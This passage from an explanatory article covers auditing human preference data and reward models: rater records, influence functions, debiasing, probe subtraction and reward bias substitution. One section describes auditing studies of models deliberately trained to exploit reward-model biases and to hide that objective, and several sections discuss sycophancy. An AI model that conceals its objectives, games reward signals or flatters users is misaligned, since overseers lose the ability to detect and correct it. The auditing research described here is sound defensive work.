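| Saliency maps | Access to the model, and images that contain the artifact | Artifacts without a clear location; false alarms |
| Concept activation | Access to the model's internal state and examples of the concept | Concepts nobody thought to test |

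## How to audit human feedback and the models trained on it

You can check a pear's label by pressing the pear, but there is no comparable way to check a rater's preference. If longer answers win 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, the raters may have valued detail, judged effort by length, or liked the content from a model that happens to write long answers.

Methods such as WIMHF can show that length predicts raters' choices. Finding out why requires information about how the raters made those choices, and most of it is lost unless the developer saves it at the time.

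### What to record

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Rater, under a fixed code name | Does a pattern come from a few people? |
| Session, and position within it | Do choices change as raters get tired? |
| Date and time | Did choices shift when the task or the models changed? |
| Exact instructions and examples | Did the developer ask for this feature? |
| Interface, including response order | Does the response on the left win more often? |
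| Source of each response | Do raters like a style, or the model that happens to use it? |
| Author of the prompt | Do people judge answers to their own questions differently? |

Outside researchers rarely have all the data an audit needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that outside researchers usually get the prompts, responses and choices, often get timestamps, and only sometimes get rater IDs. Records of raters' workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing.

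Studies of ordinary labelling show why the session and time matter. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a person who labelled about 120 photographs almost perfectly and then got sharply worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 near the end, which may mean they were paying less attention, though the trend was clear for only two of the three.

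A developer can measure changes in how an annotator labels by secretly repeating some items and showing everything in random order. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, did both. One of its two annotators gave the same label to 67 of 80 repeated items. Yet the share of recent items that this annotator called annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. Because the order was random, the change affected all kinds of items about equally, so comparisons between them remained usable.

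### Changing one condition at a time

Good records can still mislead, because conditions tend to change together. For instance, raters who work late may also get different prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an example when they compared low-stakes and high-stakes claims. The margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones in LMArena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The difference between the datasets could come from the instructions, raters, prompts or responses.

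To isolate the effect of the instructions, a developer can recruit raters from a single pool and randomly assign each rater one of two sets of instructions. All the raters judge the same few hundred pairs of responses in the same interface. If the two groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions are responsible. The same design works for time limits, screen layout, or whether raters may look up facts.

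Such an experiment measures how much raters' choices depend on a condition, but it doesn't show which condition brings out their "real" preference. If people reward longer answers when they have 30 seconds and shorter ones when they have five minutes, most developers would trust the five-minute choices. But if raters are told to reward kindness in one condition and frankness in the other, the developer has to decide which quality they want.

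### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest an experiment of this kind. Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because it feels supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. People who write a prompt containing a misconception are especially likely to believe it. The researchers therefore conjecture, but do not test, that reward models and policies will be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, which they call *author-coupled* labelling.

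The hints from existing datasets are mixed. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own prompts and lean towards agreement, but Community Alignment's raters, who also started their own conversations, leaned towards it least.

A hypothetical test shows what better evidence would look like. A developer asks people to write prompts that state something they believe, and keeps 800 in which the belief is false. One model writes two responses to each prompt, one that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. The developer randomly assigns half of the pairs to the people who wrote the prompts and the other half to other people from the same group. The prompt writers choose the agreeing response in 240 of 400 comparisons (60%), and the other people choose it in 208 of 400 (52%).

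The difference in log-odds is

ln(240/160) − ln(208/192) = 0.405 − 0.080 = 0.33,

and its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(1/240 + 1/160 + 1/208 + 1/192) = 0.14.

Dividing the unrounded figures gives a z of about 2.3. If authorship made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The result is reasonable evidence that authors choose agreement more often, but the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 15 percentage points. The independent raters' 52% is too close to 50% to show that they lean towards agreement.

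This calculation treats the 800 choices as independent, though one person's choices tend to resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of comparisons per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person judged ten pairs and ρ were 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.9 and z would fall to about 1.65, which is weak evidence. An auditor without rater IDs could not make this correction.

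Even a clear result would not show why the people who wrote the prompts choose responses that agree with them. They might hold the mistaken belief, dislike being corrected, or understand better what their prompt meant. The developer could ask the independent raters what they believe before showing them the responses. If raters who share the misconception choose the agreeing responses about as often as the prompt writers do, shared belief is the most likely explanation.

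The test also measures only choices, while the conjecture is about reward models and policies. In the earlier example, a policy that started at 30% agreement rose to 76% at β = 5 with a lead of 0.405, which is also the authors' lead here. The independent raters' lead of 0.080 would raise it only to 39%. Real training could amplify the gap much less, so the developer would need enough comparisons to train a model on each kind of data. A finding about false beliefs would also be a poor reason to exclude authors from all rating, since someone who asks for a wedding speech is probably the best judge of it.

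### The state of the rater

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider how stress might change raters' choices. They use *rater state* for a person's mood, attention and self-control while working, and *rater state shift* for a lasting change in that state caused by working conditions. They call it a *rater state confound* when the recorded choice reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement of the responses.

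Suppose a fraction f of comparisons come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The overall chance becomes

p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%, and a reward model that learns this win rate exactly scores it 0.12 points above the alternative. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

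A small effect can also be hard to detect. Even if raters choose independently, an experiment would need about 4,400 comparisons in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detection is harder when raters work under shared conditions, because their choices are then correlated. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their choices provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters.

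The hypothesis is that strained raters prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and put off advice. The first of the paper's five predictions is that this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing material. The other four concern the trained models:

- The style should be strongest in answers to distressed or lonely users and weakest in answers to factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
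- Affected models should offer more validation relative to advice.
- They should refuse less often when a prompt falls between a safety problem and a request for support.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 from each of four categories, and at least five responses per prompt from each model. It measures, for example, how early the first validating sentence appears. A pilot would apply it to three versions of Tülu 3, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training.

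Nobody has reported running either the audit or the pilot on real data. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly made Tülu comparisons, the pilot could show whether the measurements work but not whether strained annotators caused the style. A warm style could equally come from a deliberate design choice or a system prompt.

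Checking the prediction about raters is the most direct test, and it needs records that only developers and their contractors have. A developer whose raters already see distressing prompts could randomise when those prompts appear, without showing anyone more of them, and compare each rater's choices on ordinary prompts before and after seeing them.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Finding a pattern in preference data does not show that a model learned it. *Data attribution* starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a suspect group of examples and see whether the behaviour weakens. Doing this separately for each of 100,000 comparisons would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*:

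influence of d = −g_V · H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the gradient of the loss on comparison d, which indicates how training on d changes the model. V is a small set of comparisons the auditor trusts, g_V is the gradient of the loss on that set, and H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. A positive value means giving d more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they altered 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they altered 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence scores ranked altered comparisons above unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for several other scoring methods.

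Min and colleagues then looked for length bias in the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This helps in deciding which comparisons to review, but deleting every flagged label would remove many good ones, because 38 of the 100 were right and 15 were ties. The results also depend on the trusted set. To find length bias, they used comparisons in which a concise answer had won, which already assumes that concise answers should win. When they took the trusted set from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

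Ranking individual comparisons fails when no small group of them is responsible for a behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After this stage, OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under user pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%.

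Nothing in the pairs looked like the cause of the model's sycophancy. Slightly fewer of the chosen responses agreed with the user (5.9%) than of the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The researchers used an attribution method to remove the 60,000 most suspicious of about 260,000 pairs, but the model remained sycophantic. Removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had earlier eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

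The explanation was which model wrote each response. In almost half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. In the sycophancy test, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. The sycophancy apparently came from small differences across a very large number of pairs, which readers would not recognise as sycophantic.

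An auditor who read the pairs would probably have found nothing wrong with this dataset, but a record of which model wrote each response would have pointed to the cause. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. People did not choose the preferred responses, so the result may not hold when they do.

Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best of the methods designed for the task. Those methods had mostly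 found the steps in which the model learned something, whether or not it was the rewarded answer.

Retraining gave a clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched set of three runs, leaving out the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of other responses had no effect. But a planted behaviour is an easy case because the researcher knows which examples to leave out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real data comes with no list of the examples that caused a behaviour, so researchers usually test attribution methods on planted examples.

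A developer can also prepare for attribution while training the model. Methods applied after training need one or two extra passes through the training data. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids these extra passes by saving compressed gradients during the original run.

### Searching the finished model

Auditors can also look for unwanted behaviour without knowing which examples caused it. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this objective, then had teams who knew nothing about the objective investigate the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise involved 52 reward-model biases and that some of the auditing failed even after tens of hours of work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

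One technique from the exercise was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. The technique does not require access to the model's internals, but ordinary chat windows do not allow it.

A team can play such a game only once, because its members then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue plain text, raised this to 58.0%, but only when another model generated varied texts to try. Tools that examined the model's internals helped the agent with some models and hindered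 it with others.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. A high score on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that an audit would work on another.

The results for sycophancy show why auditors need more than one tool. The agent easily identified models that always flattered the user. Models that deferred to mistaken users were harder to identify. The agent succeeded in only 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of longer conversations from an automated testing tool. The summaries made the agent slightly less successful overall, partly because it spent its time on false leads.

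Comparing a model with its earlier version can suggest where to look. Kocher and colleagues give both versions the same ordinary text and calculate, for each possible next word v,

Δ(v) = score in the new version − score in the old version.

They then list the words whose scores rise most often. On a model with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of those biases. A verbal habit such as ChatGPT's goblins should be easy to find this way, but a tendency to give in to users might not be, because no particular word marks it.

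In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that are more diffuse in a model may be harder to find, and OLMo 3's sycophancy seems to have been diffuse in its training data.

### When the preference data is secret

OpenAI could trace its model's frequent mentions of goblins to one reward signal because it had the training data and the reward scores. Users could see only the model's responses. Outsiders can measure what a model does, for example by changing the opinion or the profile in a prompt and comparing the responses. That can establish that a model is sycophantic but not why, because raters, instructions, response sources and later training could all produce the same behaviour.

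If a company publishes its reward model, outsiders can also run counterfactual tests on it to see which features raise its scores. The word comparison requires the output scores of both versions of a model. If outsiders also have the training data and intermediate versions, they can retrain the model, as Blank and colleagues did with OLMo 3. Public preference datasets allow other studies, but outsiders can't tell how closely these datasets resemble a company's private data.

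Public reporting on annotation work helps auditors only a little. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, it describes low pay, high workloads and a small number of large contractors. It rarely reveals whether the people who compare responses also label disturbing material, or what they saw before choosing.

A company could publish some results while keeping its prompts and responses private. In the author-coupling test, anyone could recalculate the basic z from the four counts (240, 160, 208 and 192). If the company also published totals for each anonymous rater, they could correct z for clustering. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company assigned the raters at random, and that it had not run several versions of the test and published only one. An independent auditor with access to the original records could check both.

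## Removing artifacts, and why a repair can create another bias

Developers can try to correct for an artifact when they collect the data, when they train a model on it, or, if the data is human feedback, when they turn that feedback into a reward. Any of these repairs can remove something useful along with the artifact, or lead the model to rely on a different artifact.

### Changing how people write the examples

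Some changes to the collection protocol have worked as intended. VQA v2 paired similar photographs, which made it harder to answer from the question alone, and Parmar and colleagues' students reused fewer stock phrases when the instructions contained no examples. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) mentions two question-answering datasets, CoQA and QuAC, whose makers tried to stop annotators from reusing words from the passage. Hiring more annotators helps less, because it averages out only their personal habits.

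Cleaner examples do not always make better training data. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared four new ways of collecting NLI data with a standard one, gathering 8,500 training examples with each. All four reduced the known artifacts, especially the methods that had annotators edit pre-filled text instead of writing from scratch. But when the researchers used the data to prepare models for other language tasks, neither the four new methods nor Adversarial NLI, the dataset written to fool a model, beat the standard protocol.

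*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) collected NLI data without having workers write hypotheses. This produced about twice as many examples for the same budget, but the main results were "clearly negative", both on NLI and on transfer to other tasks.

A dataset with fewer artifacts can be a better test even if it is no better for training. In the noun-deletion experiments, models kept much less of their advantage over chance on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI. But people writing adversarial examples search for whatever one model gets wrong, so a stronger model may find cues that the first one missed, as BERT did with SWAG.

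### Letting a second model absorb the artifact

Developers who already have a flawed dataset can change the training instead. In a *product of experts*, they first train a deliberately biased model that can see only the artifact, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂(c) ∝ p(c) × b(c),

where p(c) is the main model's probability for label c and b(c) is the biased model's. After training, they discard the biased model and use the main one alone.

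The 90/80 pear example shows why this can work. With two labels, multiplying probabilities means adding log-odds. If a biased model that uses only shadows already supplies their weight of 2.20, the main model has to add only the 1.39 for skin, and any weight it put on shadows would make the combined prediction worse. The main model alone is right 80% of the time, which is 10 points worse than before on the grower's own photographs but 30 points better in an orchard where the weather is unrelated to ripeness.

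This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They started each MultiNLI hypothesis with a code that usually indicated the label, and ended it with a marker that showed whether the code was informative or random. The biased model's only input was the code. When the marker showed that the code was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the code indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. The main model had learned during training to cancel the biased model's contribution in these cases. It kept doing so after the biased model was removed, so the repair replaced a bias towards the code's label with a bias against it.

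The team solved this by letting the main model learn how much to rely on the biased model for each example, which brought the figure to 34.5%. Its best method gained 12 points on a visual question answering test whose common answers differed from those in training.

These methods require developers to know what the artifact is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes that requirement by training a weak model on the whole input so that it learns the easy patterns. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) refines this method and tests it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to label such pairs as entailment regardless of their meaning.

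| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | Accuracy when entailed | Accuracy when not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Its words in any order | 99.5% → 88.4% | 52.4% → 83.7% |
| An unbroken run of its words | 99.2% → 96.6% | 10.0% → 26.4% |
| A complete phrase or clause | 99.4% → 95.5% | 17.8% → 45.2% |

The gains are much larger than the losses, but in the last two rows the repaired model still gets most of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

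The gains in the 2026 experiment on SNLI were small. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test examples with negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%. That is about six more correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graph of how the strength of the repair affects the results shows simulated values, not measurements.

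The biased model in this experiment was weak, with an accuracy of 45.8%, when fastText had managed 67% from the hypothesis alone. A perfect NLI model would agree with it 45.8% of the time, so the repaired model's 45.00% leaves little of this particular bias to remove. But a weak biased model can absorb only some of the artifacts. (The paper also gives its accuracy as 57.7%, which cannot be right for the same test. A main model that was right 89.1% of the time would then have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of examples.)

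Despite its title, the paper does not use the product formula. It gives each training example a weight of roughly

w = 1 / (biased model's confidence)^1.5.

This lowers the weight of every example on which the biased model is confident, including those it gets wrong. These exceptions could teach the main model to ignore the artifact, and the product formula would emphasise them. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), an earlier study that used the product formula and related methods, reported gains of 4.8 points on SNLI's hard examples and 7.4 on HANS. Tests like these, where the usual cues fail, measure a repair better than ordinary SNLI accuracy does.

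A model that no longer acts on an artifact may still represent it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) trained simple classifiers to detect the bias from models' internal states and found it easier to detect after debiasing.

### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

In a reward model, developers can try to remove the internal representation itself. Fein and colleagues did this in the five reward models where they had found biases. Three were recent Skywork models, one was a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model, DeBERTa.

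To find the direction that represents length, they gave a reward model pairs of correct answers to the same maths question, one concise and one wordy. Let h be the list of numbers in the model's last layer before it computes a score. The *probe* is the difference between the averages,

p = mean(h for wordy answers) − mean(h for concise answers),

rescaled to length 1. They then replaced every h with

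h′ = h − α(p · h)p

before the model computed the score. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that points along p, as Chen and colleagues removed the subject matter from annotators' explanations. It needs no retraining.

To test for length bias, the researchers checked how often each model scored a correct answer, either concise or wordy, above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wordy correct ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. A model without length bias should do equally well with both kinds of correct answer. DeBERTa did better with the wordy ones, but several newer models did worse with them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. These models' developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining may have done for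 other features. Subtracting the probe narrowed the gap whether a model favored wordy or concise answers.

Removing directions also reduced two other biases. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and removing the direction for uncertainty reduced this drop in all five models. Removing the direction for an answer's position in a list made scores more even across positions in three of the models.

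The best amount to remove varied by model. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the level each model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and vanished at α = 1.5. For the Allen Institute's model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5 but fell to 0.10 at α = 1. Past a certain point, the subtraction removed useful information about confidence.

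The researchers tested sycophancy using questions that each reward model could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making the models agree less with users who were right, or causing other harm. The models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models also seemed too entangled with other information for a single direction to capture.

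The repairs did little damage to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair. The researchers' statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, which is a loose standard when only about 5 points separate the top five models on that benchmark. When the repaired models picked the best of 64 answers to maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

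### Written principles in place of raters

If raters' choices carry unwanted preferences, a developer might write down what to reward instead. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long document on how they should behave. They turned it into 329 separately scored criteria, of which they used 89. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each ranked a set of responses with the constitution as a guide and also scored them on the criteria. The researchers then fitted

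reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where each s is a response's score on one criterion and the weights w are those that best predict the model's rankings.

Sycophancy can't be identified from a single response, because the model may sincerely agree with the user. The grader therefore compared the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance changed.

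The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. So the same instructions produced different incentives depending on which model applied them. Since Gemma supplied both the rankings and the scores, errors in its scoring could explain some of the positive weight.

This incentive would have been hard to see in a conventional reward model, but here the researchers could change the weight. They trained the models on the response to each prompt that scored highest under the new reward. They then asked them to rate a text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for a type of text left out of training. Some difference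 remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic response a lower sycophancy score.

Changing a weight, like swapping the labels on LMArena's refusals, replaces the recorded preference with the developer's judgement, but it does so openly and for one behaviour at a time. The method cannot control behaviours that are not on the list. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from responses written in advance, so the models could not search for new ways to score well, which they can do in reinforcement learning.

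### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied a repair under reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

A token is a word or part of a word. The team ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

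| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called it a success. But the model was wrong more often on open questions, and slightly more confident. Before this training, it scored 56% on TriviaQA with an average confidence of 81%. Training without a penalty barely changed either number, so the penalty caused the change.

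Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which removing one bias from a reward redirects the optimisation towards another. They suggest that hedging makes answers longer and already lowers their reward-model scores, so a length penalty further favours dropping it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and lost accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase. The results at λ = 4 were too close to the unpenalised ones to show a clear effect, and the four runs at λ = 8 leave a wide range for TriviaQA accuracy, from 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model.

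Length is also tied to sycophancy. The team analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour them. However, sycophancy did not clearly change in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed audit set cannot tell a repair from a displaced bias

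Different rewards can fit the same preference data. If the correct answer in every comparison is also the longer one, a reward for length and a reward for correctness predict the choices equally well, just as shadows and skin both fitted the grower's first photographs. So a developer who removes one feature cannot be sure what the remaining reward measures.

The usual check is to test the repaired reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. This shows how the model rates those responses, but users get responses from a policy trained on its reward. Those responses depend on which features occur together in the policy's own writing.

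Lamparth and colleagues prove that the audit cannot settle the matter, with an example that the following table adapts. Suppose the original reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality matters. The repair removes length. In the audit set, the three features are unrelated. Optimising a reward also raises any feature that tends to accompany the rewarded ones. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes each of the other features by −β times its correlation with length in the starting policy's responses, where β is the pressure to score well. These are the changes at β = 1:

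| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Real repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | Displaced bias |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting policy differs between rows. The reward model, the repair and the audit set are the same, so any score computed from those three alone is the same too. This would still be true if the audit set had more prompts, or if we knew the true quality of every response in it.

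The proof holds only if the audit set differs from the starting policy's responses, which is usually true of public benchmarks. If the audit responses come from that policy, a developer can estimate the result of optimisation by giving high-scoring responses more weight. This estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

A repair can also change the scale of the scores without changing their order. Doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy the same but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

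### Measuring the optimised policy

The table's last three columns show what an audit leaves out. Developers can fill this gap by optimising one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one, then comparing the two policies' responses for quality and other suspect features. These measurements distinguish all four outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy each time. A short training run or best-of-N selection is enough. Developers still need a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model, and they can rule out displacement only onto the features they measure.

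They applied part of this test to Huang and colleagues' published repair, which estimates how reward rises with length across many prompts and subtracts that trend. Averaged over five reward models, the strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Against the responses chosen before the repair, those chosen after it lost slightly more often than they won with two of the reward models, and won slightly more often with two others.

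The team also reviewed 30 published works on repairing preference learning. None reported enough to show that a repair had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the team's own tests. One of the two is Fein and colleagues' probe, which made the chosen responses worse with the Allen Institute's model and better with the other four.
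- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out displacement. One of them trained a reward model as a product of experts, with a small model to absorb length, and human judges preferred the resulting policy.
- The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

This finding concerns missing evidence, so many of the repairs may still work well. The standard is also strict because it counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease, as displacement.

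### When the removed feature carries real quality

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, so a repair that stops length from affecting the reward can make the reward less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues on two ways of removing length bias, one of which balanced the data as Singhal and colleagues had done. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

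The objection also complicates the idea of displacement, because someone has to decide which features are irrelevant before anyone can say that a bias has moved. Preference data cannot fully settle that decision. Fein and colleagues' results with different values of α suggest that confidence is irrelevant when the model has no basis for its answer, but useful when it tracks how likely the answer is to be correct.

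Lamparth and colleagues propose removing the feature in steps, from none of it to all of it, and measuring the optimised policy's quality at each step. If partial removal improves quality but full removal harms it, full removal removes too much, and the developer can stop earlier. If no amount of removal helps, the feature was carrying real information.

The right amount can also differ between prompts. Bu and colleagues' own method lets the reward for length depend on the prompt, so the model can still give a long answer when asked for a detailed explanation. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting policy in 37% of comparisons and the unrepaired one in 28%. The resulting policy's responses were also shorter on average. These results come from a single training run, in which confidence and sycophancy were not measured.
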